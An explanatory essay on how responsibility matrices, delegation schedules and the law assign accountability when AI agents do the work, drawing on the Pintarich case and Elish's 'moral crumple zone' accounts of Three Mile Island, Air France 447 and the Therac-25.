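# Responsibility matrices for work shared with AI, and the moral crumple zone

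## What does a responsibility matrix promise about the person it names?

A responsibility matrix is a table that organizations use to settle who does what in a shared piece of work. Tasks run down the side, roles run along the top, and a letter in each cell gives that role's part in that task. The best-known form is the RACI chart, whose letters stand for Responsible, Accountable, Consulted and Informed. Government departments, universities, medical schools and project managers all draw up such charts. Now that AI systems draft documents, recommend decisions and prepare transactions, the charts also cover work that no person does from start to finish. They usually still name a person who answers for the result, but the letter in the cell does not establish whether that person has any real power over it.

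### How a RACI chart works

Definitions vary slightly between guides. Smith and Erwin's *Role & Responsibility Charting (RACI)*, a short manual for managers, gives definitions whose wording appears in several others. The Responsible person or people (R) do the work. The Accountable person (A) ultimately answers for the activity or decision. People who are Consulted (C) give their views before the decision, in a two-way exchange, and people who are Informed (I) hear about it afterwards. Smith and Erwin's first rule is that every row has exactly one A. If a row has no A, nobody faces a consequence when the job isn't done. Naming two Accountable people on the same row leads to an argument later, according to *Stakeholder Management and RACI* (2026), a guide from the Project Management Institute.

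In a hypothetical company, clerks prepare 100 supplier payments a day. A supervisor who works seven hours a day spends four minutes checking each payment and is listed in the matrix as accountable (A).

| Task | Clerks | Supervisor | Purchasing | Treasurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the supplier payment | R | A | C | |
| Check and approve the payment | C | A/R | | I |

One role may hold both letters, as the supervisor does in the second row. (In Smith and Erwin's sample chart, which is about a family dog, one member of the household has both letters for the trip to the vet.) Accountants use the term "maker-checker" for an arrangement like this one, in which one party prepares a transaction and a different party must approve it. The hundred checks take 400 of the supervisor's 420 minutes, so they just fit in the day.

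Smith and Erwin recommend that a group of four to ten people draw up the chart. The group picks a process, breaks it into 10 to 25 activities and describes each with a definite verb, such as "approve" or "inspect". It fills in the R's first, then the A's, then the rest, and sends the result to everyone on the chart who missed the meeting. The columns list roles rather than people's names, so the chart stays valid even if new people fill every role. The group then checks the chart by column and by row. If a column has many R's, the group asks whether one person can handle that much work. Many C's in a row suggest that the consulting may take more time than it is worth.

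Most variants of RACI add roles. The University of Essex's *Responsibility matrix* mentions RASCI, which adds Support, and RACI-VS, which adds a Verifier and a Signatory so that checking work and signing for it are separate roles. DACI instead starts with a Driver and Approvers.

### From "Approve" to "Accountable"

Gilmore and Nelson's *Responsibility Charting in Corrections* traces the responsibility matrix to a 1954 article by Alfred Larke, who presented the "linear responsibility chart" as a new tool for executive control. Robert Melcher developed parts of a group process around it in 1967, and Richard Beckhard and Reuben Harris included a section on responsibility charting in their 1977 book on organizational change.

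Gilmore and Nelson, writing in the late 1970s, also described the method in use. The Michigan Department of Corrections had split its field services into three regions in October 1976, and some months later its managers held quite different views of who now decided what. Regional, area and business managers and central staff voted individually on who played which part in 35 decisions, from leases to the return of parole violators, and then negotiated the results line by line. Ten of them thought the central office had to approve leases. The group finally agreed that the area manager would propose a lease, the regional administrator would approve it, and the central office would have no role, not even to receive notice.

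In that chart the A stood for "Approve", and the person who held it signed off on a decision or vetoed it before it took effect. That person answered for errors of commission, meaning bad decisions that went through, presumably because he or she could have stopped them. The person with the R answered for bad recommendations that others had followed and for errors of omission, such as a failure to act in time.

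The A now usually stands for "Accountable", and guides differ on how much of the old power it carries. The Association of American Medical Colleges' *RACI Charting Basics and Analysis* (2016) keeps nearly all of it, since the person with the A must sign off on a decision or veto it before anyone carries it out. Morgan's *How to Do RACI Charting and Analysis* gives the A "Yes/No/Veto" power. In the New South Wales Government's *RACI Matrix* (2021), the A belongs to the person who delegates the work and gives it the final review before it counts as complete. The shorter, more recent definitions include less of this power. New Mexico State University's *RACI Matrix Quick Guide* (2026) describes the A only as the person ultimately answerable for the result and decision, and the Project Management Institute defines it as the single person who owns the outcome and answers for it. Neither definition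 mentions a veto, although the Institute's guide says elsewhere that approval authority should stay with a human.

The wording affects who can be named. Someone who cannot refuse a payment does not meet a definition based on approval, but could meet one based on answering for the payment, because an organization can make almost anybody do that.

### When is an entry true?

Smith and Erwin use the older meaning. Their A includes yes-or-no authority and veto power, and one of their closing guidelines is "Authority must accompany accountability". They also claim that charting places accountability with the person who "really can be accountable" for the work. So an A can be false by the method's own standard. If the supervisor's manager overrules every refusal, or if the payment file goes to the bank at noon whether or not the supervisor has finished with it, the chart is wrong because the supervisor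 doesn't have the authority it shows.

A responsibility matrix seems to work as a decree for the duty to answer. Once management enters the A, the supervisor answers for the payments, just as a club member becomes treasurer when the committee appoints them. But entering a letter in a cell cannot give the supervisor time or understanding, and it gives them a veto only if management arranges the process so that a refusal stops the payment.

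An assignment is therefore truthful if the named person has the authority, time, information and skill that the entry implies. Smith and Erwin explicitly state only the need for authority. The other three are inferred from what they wrote, but the inference is reasonable because a veto is of little use to a person who cannot tell which payments to refuse. Their question about staying on top of so much already implies a need for time. Gilmore and Nelson noticed that colleagues who regard someone as only a final signature may give that person too little information and involve them too late.

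Charts also go out of date. Smith and Erwin warn that "'Drift' happens" and want managers to revisit the chart periodically, especially when the symptoms of role confusion return: worry over who makes decisions, blaming, idle time, poor morale and unbalanced workloads. Gilmore and Nelson treated the agreed chart as something like a fixed-term contract, with a date for reconsidering it. NMSU lists failing to review and update the matrix as a common mistake.

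Most of those symptoms, however, appear when people disagree about their roles. An entry may also stop being true when everyone agrees about the roles but the work changes. Because the columns list roles, the chart still applies after a complete change of staff, but it doesn't show changes in the volume of work. A row for approving payments has one A whether it covers ten payments a day or ten thousand. Smith and Erwin ask whether someone can stay on top of so much when a column is full of R's, but when it has too many A's, they ask only whether some of the accountability could move down the organization. Morgan comes closer by asking whether a role with many A's has become a bottleneck. Yet a bottleneck is visible only while work piles up, and work doesn't pile up if the person simply approves it faster. Unbalanced workloads are the only item on Smith and Erwin's list that might reveal the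 problem, if somebody were looking.

### Delegation schedules

The same question applies to delegation schedules, which formally list what each role may approve or commit the organization to, and up to what limits. Under UniSQ's *Financial Delegations Schedule*, which took effect at the Australian university in January 2026, most deans may commit up to $100,000 and the vice-chancellor up to $10 million, and any payment above $5,000 needs two authorized signatories. A senior holder who is away may pass the authority to trained staff but keeps the responsibility. Under the Scottish Government's *Scheme of Delegation*, officials delegate only when they are confident in the recipient's capabilities, a condition that RACI guides tend to leave out. The most senior officials remain accountable for the whole even when they delegate.

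The limits mostly concern money. In the University of Auckland's *Financial Delegations Policy*, they apply to each transaction, and staff may not split one commitment into several orders to stay under them. Budgets limit total spending, but neither kind of limit covers how many approvals one person gives in a day. The university approved the policy in May 2021 and set a review for May 2022. A copy from June 2026 still carries that review date, so the review may be overdue, or perhaps nobody updated the page.

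### Doing, answering, deserving blame and being liable

Suppose a forged invoice gets through at the invented company and $30,000 goes to a stranger. The clerk who prepared the payment did the work, which is what the R records, but the supervisor has to answer for the loss. The UK Government's *Functional Standards Common Glossary* defines an accountable person as someone who must justify actions or decisions to a person or body with greater authority. This is answerability, the duty to explain and respond for an outcome, and the supervisor can have it without being at fault.

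Blameworthiness means deserving blame for an outcome because of one's own fault. Whether the supervisor is blameworthy depends on facts the chart doesn't include, such as whether a careful reader would have spotted the forgery in four minutes.

Liability is a legal duty to pay or to bear a penalty, and it can fall on a party who did nothing wrong. The standard example in American law is *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), under which an employer may owe damages if an employee injures somebody in the course of the job. The University of Delaware's *Respondeat superior* describes this as liability without fault. SHRM's *Can a company be held liable*, citing a law dictionary, explains that such liability rests solely on the relationship between employer and employee.

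Philosophers make similar distinctions. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI systems, builds on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's division of responsibility into role, causal, legal and moral kinds, and treats causing an outcome as generally necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) divides moral responsibility further, into being the author of an outcome and being liable to moral sanction for it. It calls the latter "accountability", which could be confused with the A in a RACI chart. Being marked A doesn't make someone liable to moral sanction, because people fill in the chart before they can know who will be at fault.

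In practice, people shift from one meaning to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* observes that people typically talk of "holding responsible" when they are blaming somebody, and an investigator who finds a name under the A may take it as a finding of fault. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed in this way for a system's failure but had limited control over it.

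### AI that drafts, recommends or acts

In AI-in-the-loop work, an AI system prepares, recommends or takes a decision in a process that also involves people. When a company pays an invoice, for example, the system might copy the payee, amount and bank details into a payment record, which a clerk then corrects. It might instead mark the payment "pay" or "hold" and leave the decision to a person. Or it might release the money itself, and people see the payment afterwards or not at all. The Project Management Institute advises teams to write down, for any AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with some independence), which matters it can only advise on, which steps it can take unaided and which steps a person has to approve every time.

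The system does not take on a duty in any of these cases. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* argues that AI systems can have tasks but no moral or legal duties, because they are neither legal persons nor moral agents. The tasks can move to the machine, while the duties that go with the A stay with a person. The boundary between recommending and acting is also less firm than it looks on paper, because it depends on the person in between. If the supervisor approves everything the system marks "pay", the system is effectively making the decision.

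At the invented company, an AI agent now prepares the payments instead of the clerks. It produces 1,200 a day, and the supervisor must still approve each one before it is released. Nobody edits the chart. The clerks' R is plainly out of date, and somebody will probably notice. The A looks fine, because the supervisor still has the job, the login and the right to refuse any payment. But the supervisor's 420 minutes a day now allow only 21 seconds per payment. At the old standard of four minutes each, the checks would take 80 hours a day, the work of between eleven and twelve supervisors. One supervisor keeping to that standard would get through 105 payments a day and leave 1,095 unapproved.

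## Where does the AI go in the matrix and in the delegation schedule?

At the invented company, the clerks no longer prepare the payments, so their R has to be removed. Writers disagree about what should replace it. Most of them work for consultancies or software vendors, and their pages are evidence of what advisers recommend but don't establish whether it works.

### Four versions of one row

The table shows the company's row for preparing a supplier payment in four versions. Purchasing has a C in all of them.

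| How the chart treats the AI | Agent that prepares payments | Orchestrating agent | Supervisor | Added fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a tool | No column | No column | A/R | None |
| As the one doing the work | R | No column | A | None |
| As a team with its own manager | R | A | No column | None |
| As an agent with its own record | R | No column | A | Autonomy level: 3. Evidence: purchase order, goods receipt. Rollback owner: treasurer |

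An AI that counts as a tool gets no letter, just as a spreadsheet gets none. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *The Integrator Advantage*, chart AI agents in small and medium-sized companies in this way. They list eight activities, from choosing a use case to responding to an incident, and make a human role or unit accountable for each. Gerald, in *AI Agents in Your RACI*, a software vendor's guide, offers a reason for leaving agents out: RACI works only if every cell contains a person, and a cell with an agent's name in it looks just as complete as one with a human's. The tool version makes it easy to find somebody to ask about a payment. But it also gives the impression that the supervisor personally prepares 1,200 payments a day, and it hides the existence of an agent whose instructions and data somebody ought to control. (COSO, a body that publishes guidance on internal control, has called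 for a RACI that covers prompts and data.)

Gerald nevertheless lets agents hold an R, provided that a named person approves the output before it has any consequences. McDaniel (2026), writing for the research and advisory firm Gartner, gives similar advice. He tells organizations to accept AI as a permanent member of the R column and to look for every task where the R's work is already a repetitive digital process. Experts with a C should spend less time answering basic questions and more time tuning the AI that answers them. The A stays with a human "for now", because an AI cannot yet stand before a board and explain a lapse. McDaniel's example is an outage at Amazon Web Services, which the company blamed on the people who had let an AI agent's code into production.

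This version shows that a machine does the work, which the tool version doesn't. It still doesn't show how much work the person with the A has to check. McDaniel warns that these people now manage outputs at volumes and speeds that humans may struggle with, and proposes more training and a move from verifying work to monitoring and auditing it. Yet McDaniel also wants flatter organizations and asks whether they still need layers of middle management. With fewer managers, each person with an A would have to answer for more work.

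KPMG's *As AI Agents Scale Across the Enterprise, Who Is Accountable* (2026) describes a survey in which 63% of organizations required a person to validate agents' outputs, up from 22% in the first quarter of 2025. These figures cover only whether validation is required and don't measure how long anyone spends on each output.

In a multi-agent system, an orchestrating agent hands out tasks to specialist agents and checks the results. Neam's *RACI*, a chapter of documentation for one such system, gives the orchestrator the A on every task, on the grounds that only it has the full context. Exactly one specialist agent holds the R for each task. If a result fails the check, the orchestrator can retry the task or give it to another agent, and it turns to a human only after a set number of retries.

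The log from such a system records which agent did each step and which checks the result passed, in more detail than any human chart. Neam reports that removing the RACI rules left a test model's accuracy unchanged but cut a traceability score from 1.00 to 0.20. The drop is unsurprising because the rules also produce the records that the score depends on. But the chart includes no people. In one of Neam's examples, an engineer asks who approved a deployment that looks faulty and gets the name of the orchestrator. If a forged invoice got through at the invented company, the treasurer could learn which agent had approved it and when, but would still have to find a person to ask.

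The last version keeps the A with the person and records more about the agent. Koch and Wellbrock want a register that lists each agent's business owner, technical owner, permissions, audit trail and shutdown method. They also rank autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 3 an agent uses other software but needs a person's approval. At level 4 it completes standard cases alone and escalates the rest. In their example, an invoice agent compares each invoice with the purchase order and the goods receipt and prepares a proposal, but it cannot change supplier records or release a payment above a threshold. Gerald would add a human sponsor who sets the agent's limits and a human auditor who reads its logs.

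At the invented company, the supervisor would know from these fields what evidence to look for and whom to call if a payment run had to be reversed. This version is the most informative of the four, but like the original chart, it leaves out the volume of work, so the company would have to add a field for that.

### Sorting decisions by ambiguity and risk

*Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026) starts from the decision instead of the role. Its AI Decision Matrix, published by MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR) in June 2026, draws on 30 interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. The matrix sorts decisions by ambiguity, meaning how clearly the data determines the answer, and by risk, meaning how much harm a wrong decision does and how hard it is to reverse. Most of the examples come from One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company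 that was running more than 50 AI agents in early 2026.

| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | What people do | Example at One NZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | A process owner watches for patterns | Grouping customers for a campaign |
| Consequential | Low | High | Leaders set limits, and staff monitor and handle exceptions | Upgrading a customer's plan |
| Exploratory | High | Low | Teams judge the AI's ideas and learn from the results | Drafting campaign content |
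| Strategic | High | High | Executives define the problem and own the outcome | Managing power use across the network |

They also break each decision into framing (defining the problem and its limits), acting (weighing options, authorizing one and carrying it out) and learning (monitoring the outcome, answering for it and improving the system). A RACI chart covers all of this with a single letter. With the three parts separated, a company can let the AI act while people keep the framing and the learning.

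Supplier payments would probably count as consequential, since the rules for paying an invoice are clear and mistakes are expensive. A single $40 invoice looks routine, though, so the category depends on whether the company classifies each payment separately or the day's run as a whole. For consequential decisions, Sebastian and colleagues have people monitor the AI and handle exceptions. One NZ concluded that having a person respond to every customer question would slow the service without necessarily improving it. By that reasoning, the supervisor shouldn't approve all 1,200 payments.

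One NZ requires every agent it deploys to have a named business owner who answers for its outcomes. For an agent that reconciled financial records, the owner was the chief financial officer, while a finance leader in the AI and data team developed the agent and looked after it day to day. The owner's job is different from the supervisor's. The chief financial officer answers for the agent as a whole and can presumably have it changed or switched off, but doesn't sign off on each reconciliation.

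McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* makes a similar distinction for workflows that people lead with help from agents. The user is accountable for the outputs, and whoever builds, trains or tunes the agent is accountable for its accuracy and guardrails. In a RACI chart, these duties need two rows, one for the payment and one for the agent, each with its own A. McKinsey expects the two duties to merge once agents lead the workflow. One role would then hold both just as the agent takes over most of the work.

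The CISR matrix is a sensible way to sort decisions, but the evidence behind it is thin. The researchers interviewed executives and members of their teams, and the published examples don't include the view of anyone who reviews an agent's output all day. One NZ also approved some of the material about itself. Interviews like these can't show whether companies that use the matrix make fewer mistakes.

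### Spending limits and borrowed logins

The company also has to decide what the agent may commit it to. Suppose its delegation schedule lets the agent release any payment of up to $500 without approval. When clerks prepared 100 payments a day, that limit would have capped the company's exposure at $50,000 a day. With the agent handling 1,200 a day, the exposure could reach $600,000 without any single payment breaking the rule. A limit per transaction worked partly because people are slow, so an agent also needs a limit on its daily total, and perhaps on the number of payments.

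Sub-delegation, in which someone with authority passes part of it on, is harder to apply to software. Schedules usually pass authority to a class of people. For example, an amendment to Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with disability, lets "qualified and experienced" staff at a particular public service grade ban unsafe providers (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)*, August 2026). An agent has no grade, though the Scottish Government's test of confidence in the recipient could in principle apply to it. However, a new model or a change to the agent's instructions might make that confidence out of date overnight.

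A company can avoid deciding where the AI goes by letting the agent log in as the supervisor. The payment system would then record the supervisor as approving payments the supervisor never saw. If the agent had also prepared those payments, it would have done both steps of a maker-checker control, but the record would still show two parties.

Koch and Wellbrock advise against running an agent through a shared account or permanently under a human identity. They want each agent to have its own identity, an explicit delegation, revocable credentials and no more access than the task requires. They cite a Cloud Security Alliance report in which 68% of the organizations surveyed could not clearly distinguish human activity from that of AI agents. At such an organization, a supervisor's name on an approval is weak evidence that the supervisor approved anything.

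### Can software exercise an officer's power?

Public bodies have less freedom here than a company deciding how to spend its own money, because statutes often give powers to particular office-holders. *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, concerned a computer-generated letter that the responsible officer had not read.

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian tax office about A$1.16 million, of which roughly $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. The law gave that power to the Commissioner of Taxation, who had delegated it to a Deputy Commissioner. An officer in Hobart had authority to use it in the Deputy Commissioner's name. The delegation was valid, but the officer wrongly believed that any waiver above $75,000 needed a more senior person's approval.

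The officer entered some details into a template, and the system sent a letter that appeared to accept $839,115.43 as full settlement, including interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money from a bank and paid on time. The tax office later said that it had never decided to waive the interest, and in 2016 it waived only a very small part.

All three judges thought Pintarich had relied on the natural reading of the letter. Two of them still found for the tax office. They held that a decision generally requires somebody to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it in an outward act. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision to waive it. Justice Kerr dissented. The officer had the authority and was doing the job, and the letter looked like a decision to everyone outside the office. In Kerr's view, an agency should not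 be able to disown such a letter because its officer had meant something else. Kerr also thought the expectation of a human mental process might soon be "an artefact of the past".

The majority thought the situation was unlikely to arise often, but Kerr doubted this. An attempt to take the case to the High Court failed. LegalWise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* warned that the tax office could now make the same argument about other automated correspondence.

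It is unclear how far the ruling reaches, and the majority accepted that its general test might not suit every issue. A supervisor who looks at a payment for 21 seconds and approves it has presumably reached some conclusion. That is harder to say of an official who approves a batch of 200 recommendations unread, although that official, unlike the one in Hobart, at least intends to approve them. In *Pintarich*, the taxpayer, not the officer or the agency, bore the cost of the unread letter.

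Parliament can avoid the problem by providing for computer decisions in the statute. Kerr cited section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011, which lets a computer program make decisions that count as those of a government agency. By 2024, Australian statutes contained 46 such provisions, according to *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026).

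Federal drafters now treat such a provision as necessary whenever a system makes a decision under legislation. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) adds that the law must nominate a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility. Drafters usually do this by treating the system's decision as that person's own. The nominee is typically a minister or the head of an agency, though the guidance also allows it to be the agency itself if the agency is a separate legal entity. The nomination resembles an A entered in the matrix by statute, because it makes the nominee answerable for the decision even if the nominee knows nothing about the case.

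In 2026, the new NDIS bill went further by letting the scheme's chief executive arrange for computer programs to take actions that involve exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment or forming a state of mind. Brennan and colleagues, who opposed the clause, knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly allowed automated discretion. The clause bears directly on *Pintarich*, where the case failed because there was no mental process.

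Parliament had passed the legislation by late August (NDIS, 2026). According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), one amendment requires the chief executive to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. The department's summary of the August amendments lists no other change to automation, so the power over discretionary decisions probably survived. Under the bill, that part of the law was to start on the seventh day after royal assent, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026).

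Australia still had no general statute on automated government decisions in September 2026. That month, Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* proposed one that would require human oversight and a power to override the system in high-risk cases. A narrower duty, to be open about automated decisions that use personal information, begins in December 2026. Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* explains that this duty can also cover software that only recommends a decision or guides the person who makes it. An organization therefore can't necessarily avoid the duty by calling its AI a tool and pointing to the human who signs off on the decision.

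### "R but never A"

Gerald states as a rule without exceptions that an agent can never hold the A. McDaniel agrees, though only for the present. Their argument seems to run as follows:

- Holding an R takes only the ability to do the work, which an AI may have.
- Holding an A means answering for the result.
- An AI cannot answer for a result.
- Therefore a person must hold the A.

The claim about the R is true of modern charts, where the letter marks whoever does the work, but it would have been false of the Michigan corrections chart, where the R also carried a duty to answer for the work. An agent that takes over that kind of R does the work but doesn't take on the duty. Gerald seems uneasy about this too, and warns that an agent's R gives an illusion of clarity.

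An A may or may not mean answering for the work, depending on which guide the company follows. If it means the power to approve or veto, as it originally did, software can hold it. A program that blocks every payment without a matching purchase order has a veto, and Neam's orchestrator works in much the same way.

The arguments that an AI cannot answer for its work are mixed. Gerald argues that an agent lacks professional standing, legal liability and contextual judgment. Judgment varies by task and improves with new models, so it can't support a rule without exceptions. Liability is a poor test because the supervisor can hold the A even without a legal duty to repay a lost $30,000. McDaniel's point about explaining a lapse to the board is weaker than it looks, since an agent can produce an account of what it did, and its log may be more complete than the supervisor's memory. The best reason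 for the rule is that an agent has no duty to give that account and no job to lose if the account is bad. This would hold even for a very capable system, at least until law and institutions changed.

A person must hold the A, but that doesn't identify anyone who can do what the entry implies. Gerald argues that a person becomes more accountable when an agent acts, because they chose to deploy it and set its limits. That is plausible for a sponsor at director level, but the supervisor at the invented company chose neither the agent nor the number of payments.

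Koch and Wellbrock warn against turning employees into "liability buffers" for badly designed systems. They say anyone who must review an output needs time, criteria, access to the evidence, training and the authority to reject or correct it. The supervisor can reject a payment but doesn't have time to check it.

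## What is a moral crumple zone, and how does it differ from ordinary blame?

If a forged invoice gets through at the invented company, the supervisor will probably take the blame, because the approval carries their name and the agent has no job to lose. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argued that the person nearest to an automated system can play a similar part when the system fails. People hold that person responsible for something they had only limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation but harms the person.

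Ordinary blame is supposed to follow fault. A clerk who pays a friend's fake company deserves blame for it, whatever software the clerk's employer uses. In a moral crumple zone, a person receives blame out of proportion to their control because of how the system divides the work.

### Autopilots in court

The idea grew out of *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015), a history of aviation autopilots. By 1947 a US military plane could fly itself from Newfoundland to England by following a program on punched cards, leaving most of its crew with little to do. Elish and Hwang found that courts fitted autopilots into existing law without much trouble, and that responsibility for crashes stayed with pilots and airlines rather than shifting to the designers of these systems.

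In *Klein v. United States* (1975), for example, a small plane flew into the turbulence behind a jet and crashed. The plaintiff blamed the air traffic controllers, but the court held that the pilot had caused the crash by not using the autopilot and misusing other instruments. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962), the plaintiff argued that the crew had accidentally turned off the autopilot because its switch had no guard. The manufacturer won because its manual warned about the danger.

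Courts did not always fault the pilots. In *Federal Insurance v. Piper Aircraft*, an appeals court upheld a verdict against the aircraft manufacturer over an autopilot malfunction. The defendant in the early cases was typically the airline, so although courts often faulted the pilots, the cases don't show that pilots personally paid damages. Two aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that plaintiffs now very rarely win against autopilot manufacturers.

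A US federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.3, makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and the "final authority" over it. This resembles the older kind of A in a RACI chart, since one person has both the power to decide and the duty to answer for the outcome. The rule has stayed the same for decades, while computers have taken over much of what the pilot used to control.

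### Three Mile Island

Elish's first main case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. At about 4 a.m., two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut itself down and backup pumps started, as designed. But a relief valve opened and jammed, so cooling water drained away. Somebody had also left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, which blocked the backup supply. By Elish's account, nothing in the control room showed this.

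The operators knew something was wrong. They had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Thinking too much water was flowing, they shut off the remaining emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its uranium melted.

Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* reported on its front page that human error was mainly to blame. An Associated Press story in May opened with the operators' mistakes and mentioned the control room's confusing design only at the end. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures.

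That is probably true of the last few steps, but it leaves out the plant managers, who had known about the clogging for weeks and chosen not to shut the reactor down. Workers had also been following instructions to test the valves in a way that saved time and money. The operators made a bad decision based on bad information, and other people had decided what information they would get.

### Air France 447

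On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked its Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot switched off and the aircraft entered a mode in which its computers no longer prevented a stall. (A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift.) The captain, who as pilot in command would be the final authority under the American rule, had already left the cockpit, so two copilots were at the controls, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012).

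One copilot pulled the nose up, and soon a synthetic voice said "STALL". Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down. Elish accepts that these pilots should have had the knowledge and the time to do this, but the copilot kept pulling back. At one point the other pilot was pushing forward, and neither knew what the other was doing because the controls gave no physical sign of it.

The stall warning made matters worse. When the angle reached 41 degrees, the computer treated the reading as invalid and the warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. Raising the nose, which was the wrong move, silenced it again. The plane hit the water less than five minutes after the sensors froze.

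France's accident investigators, the BEA, stated in their *Final Report* (2012) that their work was not meant to assign blame. They described poor feedback from the aircraft's systems and gaps in training as well as the crew's mistakes. Elish found that American news outlets still led with the pilots. CNN reported in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem.

Seventeen years after the crash, on May 21, 2026, the Paris court of appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). It firmly rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the crash. In *Les fautes retenues* (2026), its list of the companies' faults, the court found that Airbus should have added a cockpit message explaining the failure and introduced a stall recovery procedure before the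 accident. It also found that Airbus had underrated the danger and been slow to warn airlines, and that Air France had not trained its crews for the situation or made proper use of their reports of earlier incidents.

A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023. It found some imprudence but no indisputable causal link to the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court, so the convictions may not stand.

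### How certification leaves only the pilot to fail

Regulators test an autopilot on the assumption that a person will take over if it malfunctions. American guidance allows three seconds between when the pilot recognizes a malfunction and when they start to correct it, or one second during maneuvers and the approach to landing. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that supported these numbers.

An autopilot meets this part of the standard if a pilot who reacts within that time can still keep the plane safe. If a real pilot reacts too late, the autopilot has still done everything its certificate required. Elish points out that no certificate covers the handover itself, when machine and human have to work together. Formally, then, only the pilot can have failed.

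The guidance on delays and the pilot-in-command rule are both American, and the guidance covers smaller aircraft, so it would not have applied to the A330. But similar reasoning appears in the history of the Airbus sensors. According to Fear of Landing's *The Pilots, the Probes, and the AF447 Verdict* (2026), an article by an aviation writer, the BEA found 36 documented cases of serious airspeed problems that Airbus attributed to ice in the sensors. Airbus kept the fault in the category "major". In the appeal court's view, the next category up, "hazardous", would have allowed the aircraft to be grounded. Airbus maintained each time that the systems had worked as designed, but a system that does so can still depend on pilots doing something that nobody has trained them to do.

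### The Therac-25

Elish also gives a case in which the operators escaped blame. The Therac-25 was a computerized radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in at least six accidents in the 1980s. If a technician quickly typed a particular incorrect series of commands, the machine delivered radiation but showed an error indicating that it hadn't. Technicians then gave the dose again. Patients sued the manufacturer, and newspapers described the accidents as a computer mistake.

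| | Three Mile Island | Air France 447 | Therac-25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What operators could tell | Something was wrong, but a key reading misled them | Airspeed was unreliable, and the stall warning came and went | The screen indicated that the patient had received no dose |
| What they did | Shut off the emergency pumps | Raised the nose | Repeated the dose |
| Whom the press blamed | Operators | Pilots | The computer |

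Elish draws several conditions from the comparison. Crumple zones tend to form right after a highly publicized accident, before anyone has investigated it properly. The Therac-25 accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already assigned fault to the manufacturer. It also matters whether the operator seems to have had a chance to step in. The technicians had no sign of trouble except patients' reports of pain. Finally, the Therac-25 plainly malfunctioned, whereas Elish regards the other two systems as having performed as designed. (That is a stretch for Three Mile Island, where a valve jammed.)

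These conditions are plausible, but the Therac-25 case differs from the others in all of these ways at once, so the comparison can't show which conditions mattered. The delay that may have spared the technicians was also dangerous. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsafe at any AUC* that overconfidence in the machine's design led people to ignore or discount the incidents.

### Scapegoats, sponges, gaps and sinks

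Several related terms describe other ways in which blame can go wrong.

| Term | What it would look like at the invented company |
|---|---|
| Moral crumple zone | People blame the supervisor, who had 21 seconds to look at the forged invoice, and go on trusting the agent |
| Scapegoat | Managers who know they are at fault pick someone else to blame |
| Liability sponge | The supervisor bears the legal penalty for a failure that many people contributed to |
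| Responsibility gap | Nobody can fairly take the blame |
| Accountability sink | An unpaid supplier complains, and staff reply that the system decides and nobody can change it |

Elish argues that a moral crumple zone is more than scapegoating, because the system's design directs blame toward the operator even if nobody intends it. Somebody usually chooses a scapegoat, who may have had nothing to do with the failure. Elish allows that some crumple zones are intentional, and in those cases the two ideas overlap.

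The term "liability sponge" comes from the 2015 paper on autopilots and describes an operator who absorbs liability for actions spread across a system. Elish's later article is mostly about how the public assigns blame, with little about legal liability, and adds that the technology benefits.

A responsibility gap can lead to a moral crumple zone. If nobody clearly deserves the blame, people may blame the nearest human. Elish uses her concept to describe how operators absorb responsibility when such gaps arise.

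In his 2024 book *The Unaccountability Machine*, Dan Davies uses "accountability sink" for an arrangement that hands a decision to a rule or process, so that the people affected cannot reach anyone who can change it. A moral crumple zone differs because the blame falls on a particular person. The same company could have both, if outsiders found nobody to answer them while an internal investigation blamed the supervisor.

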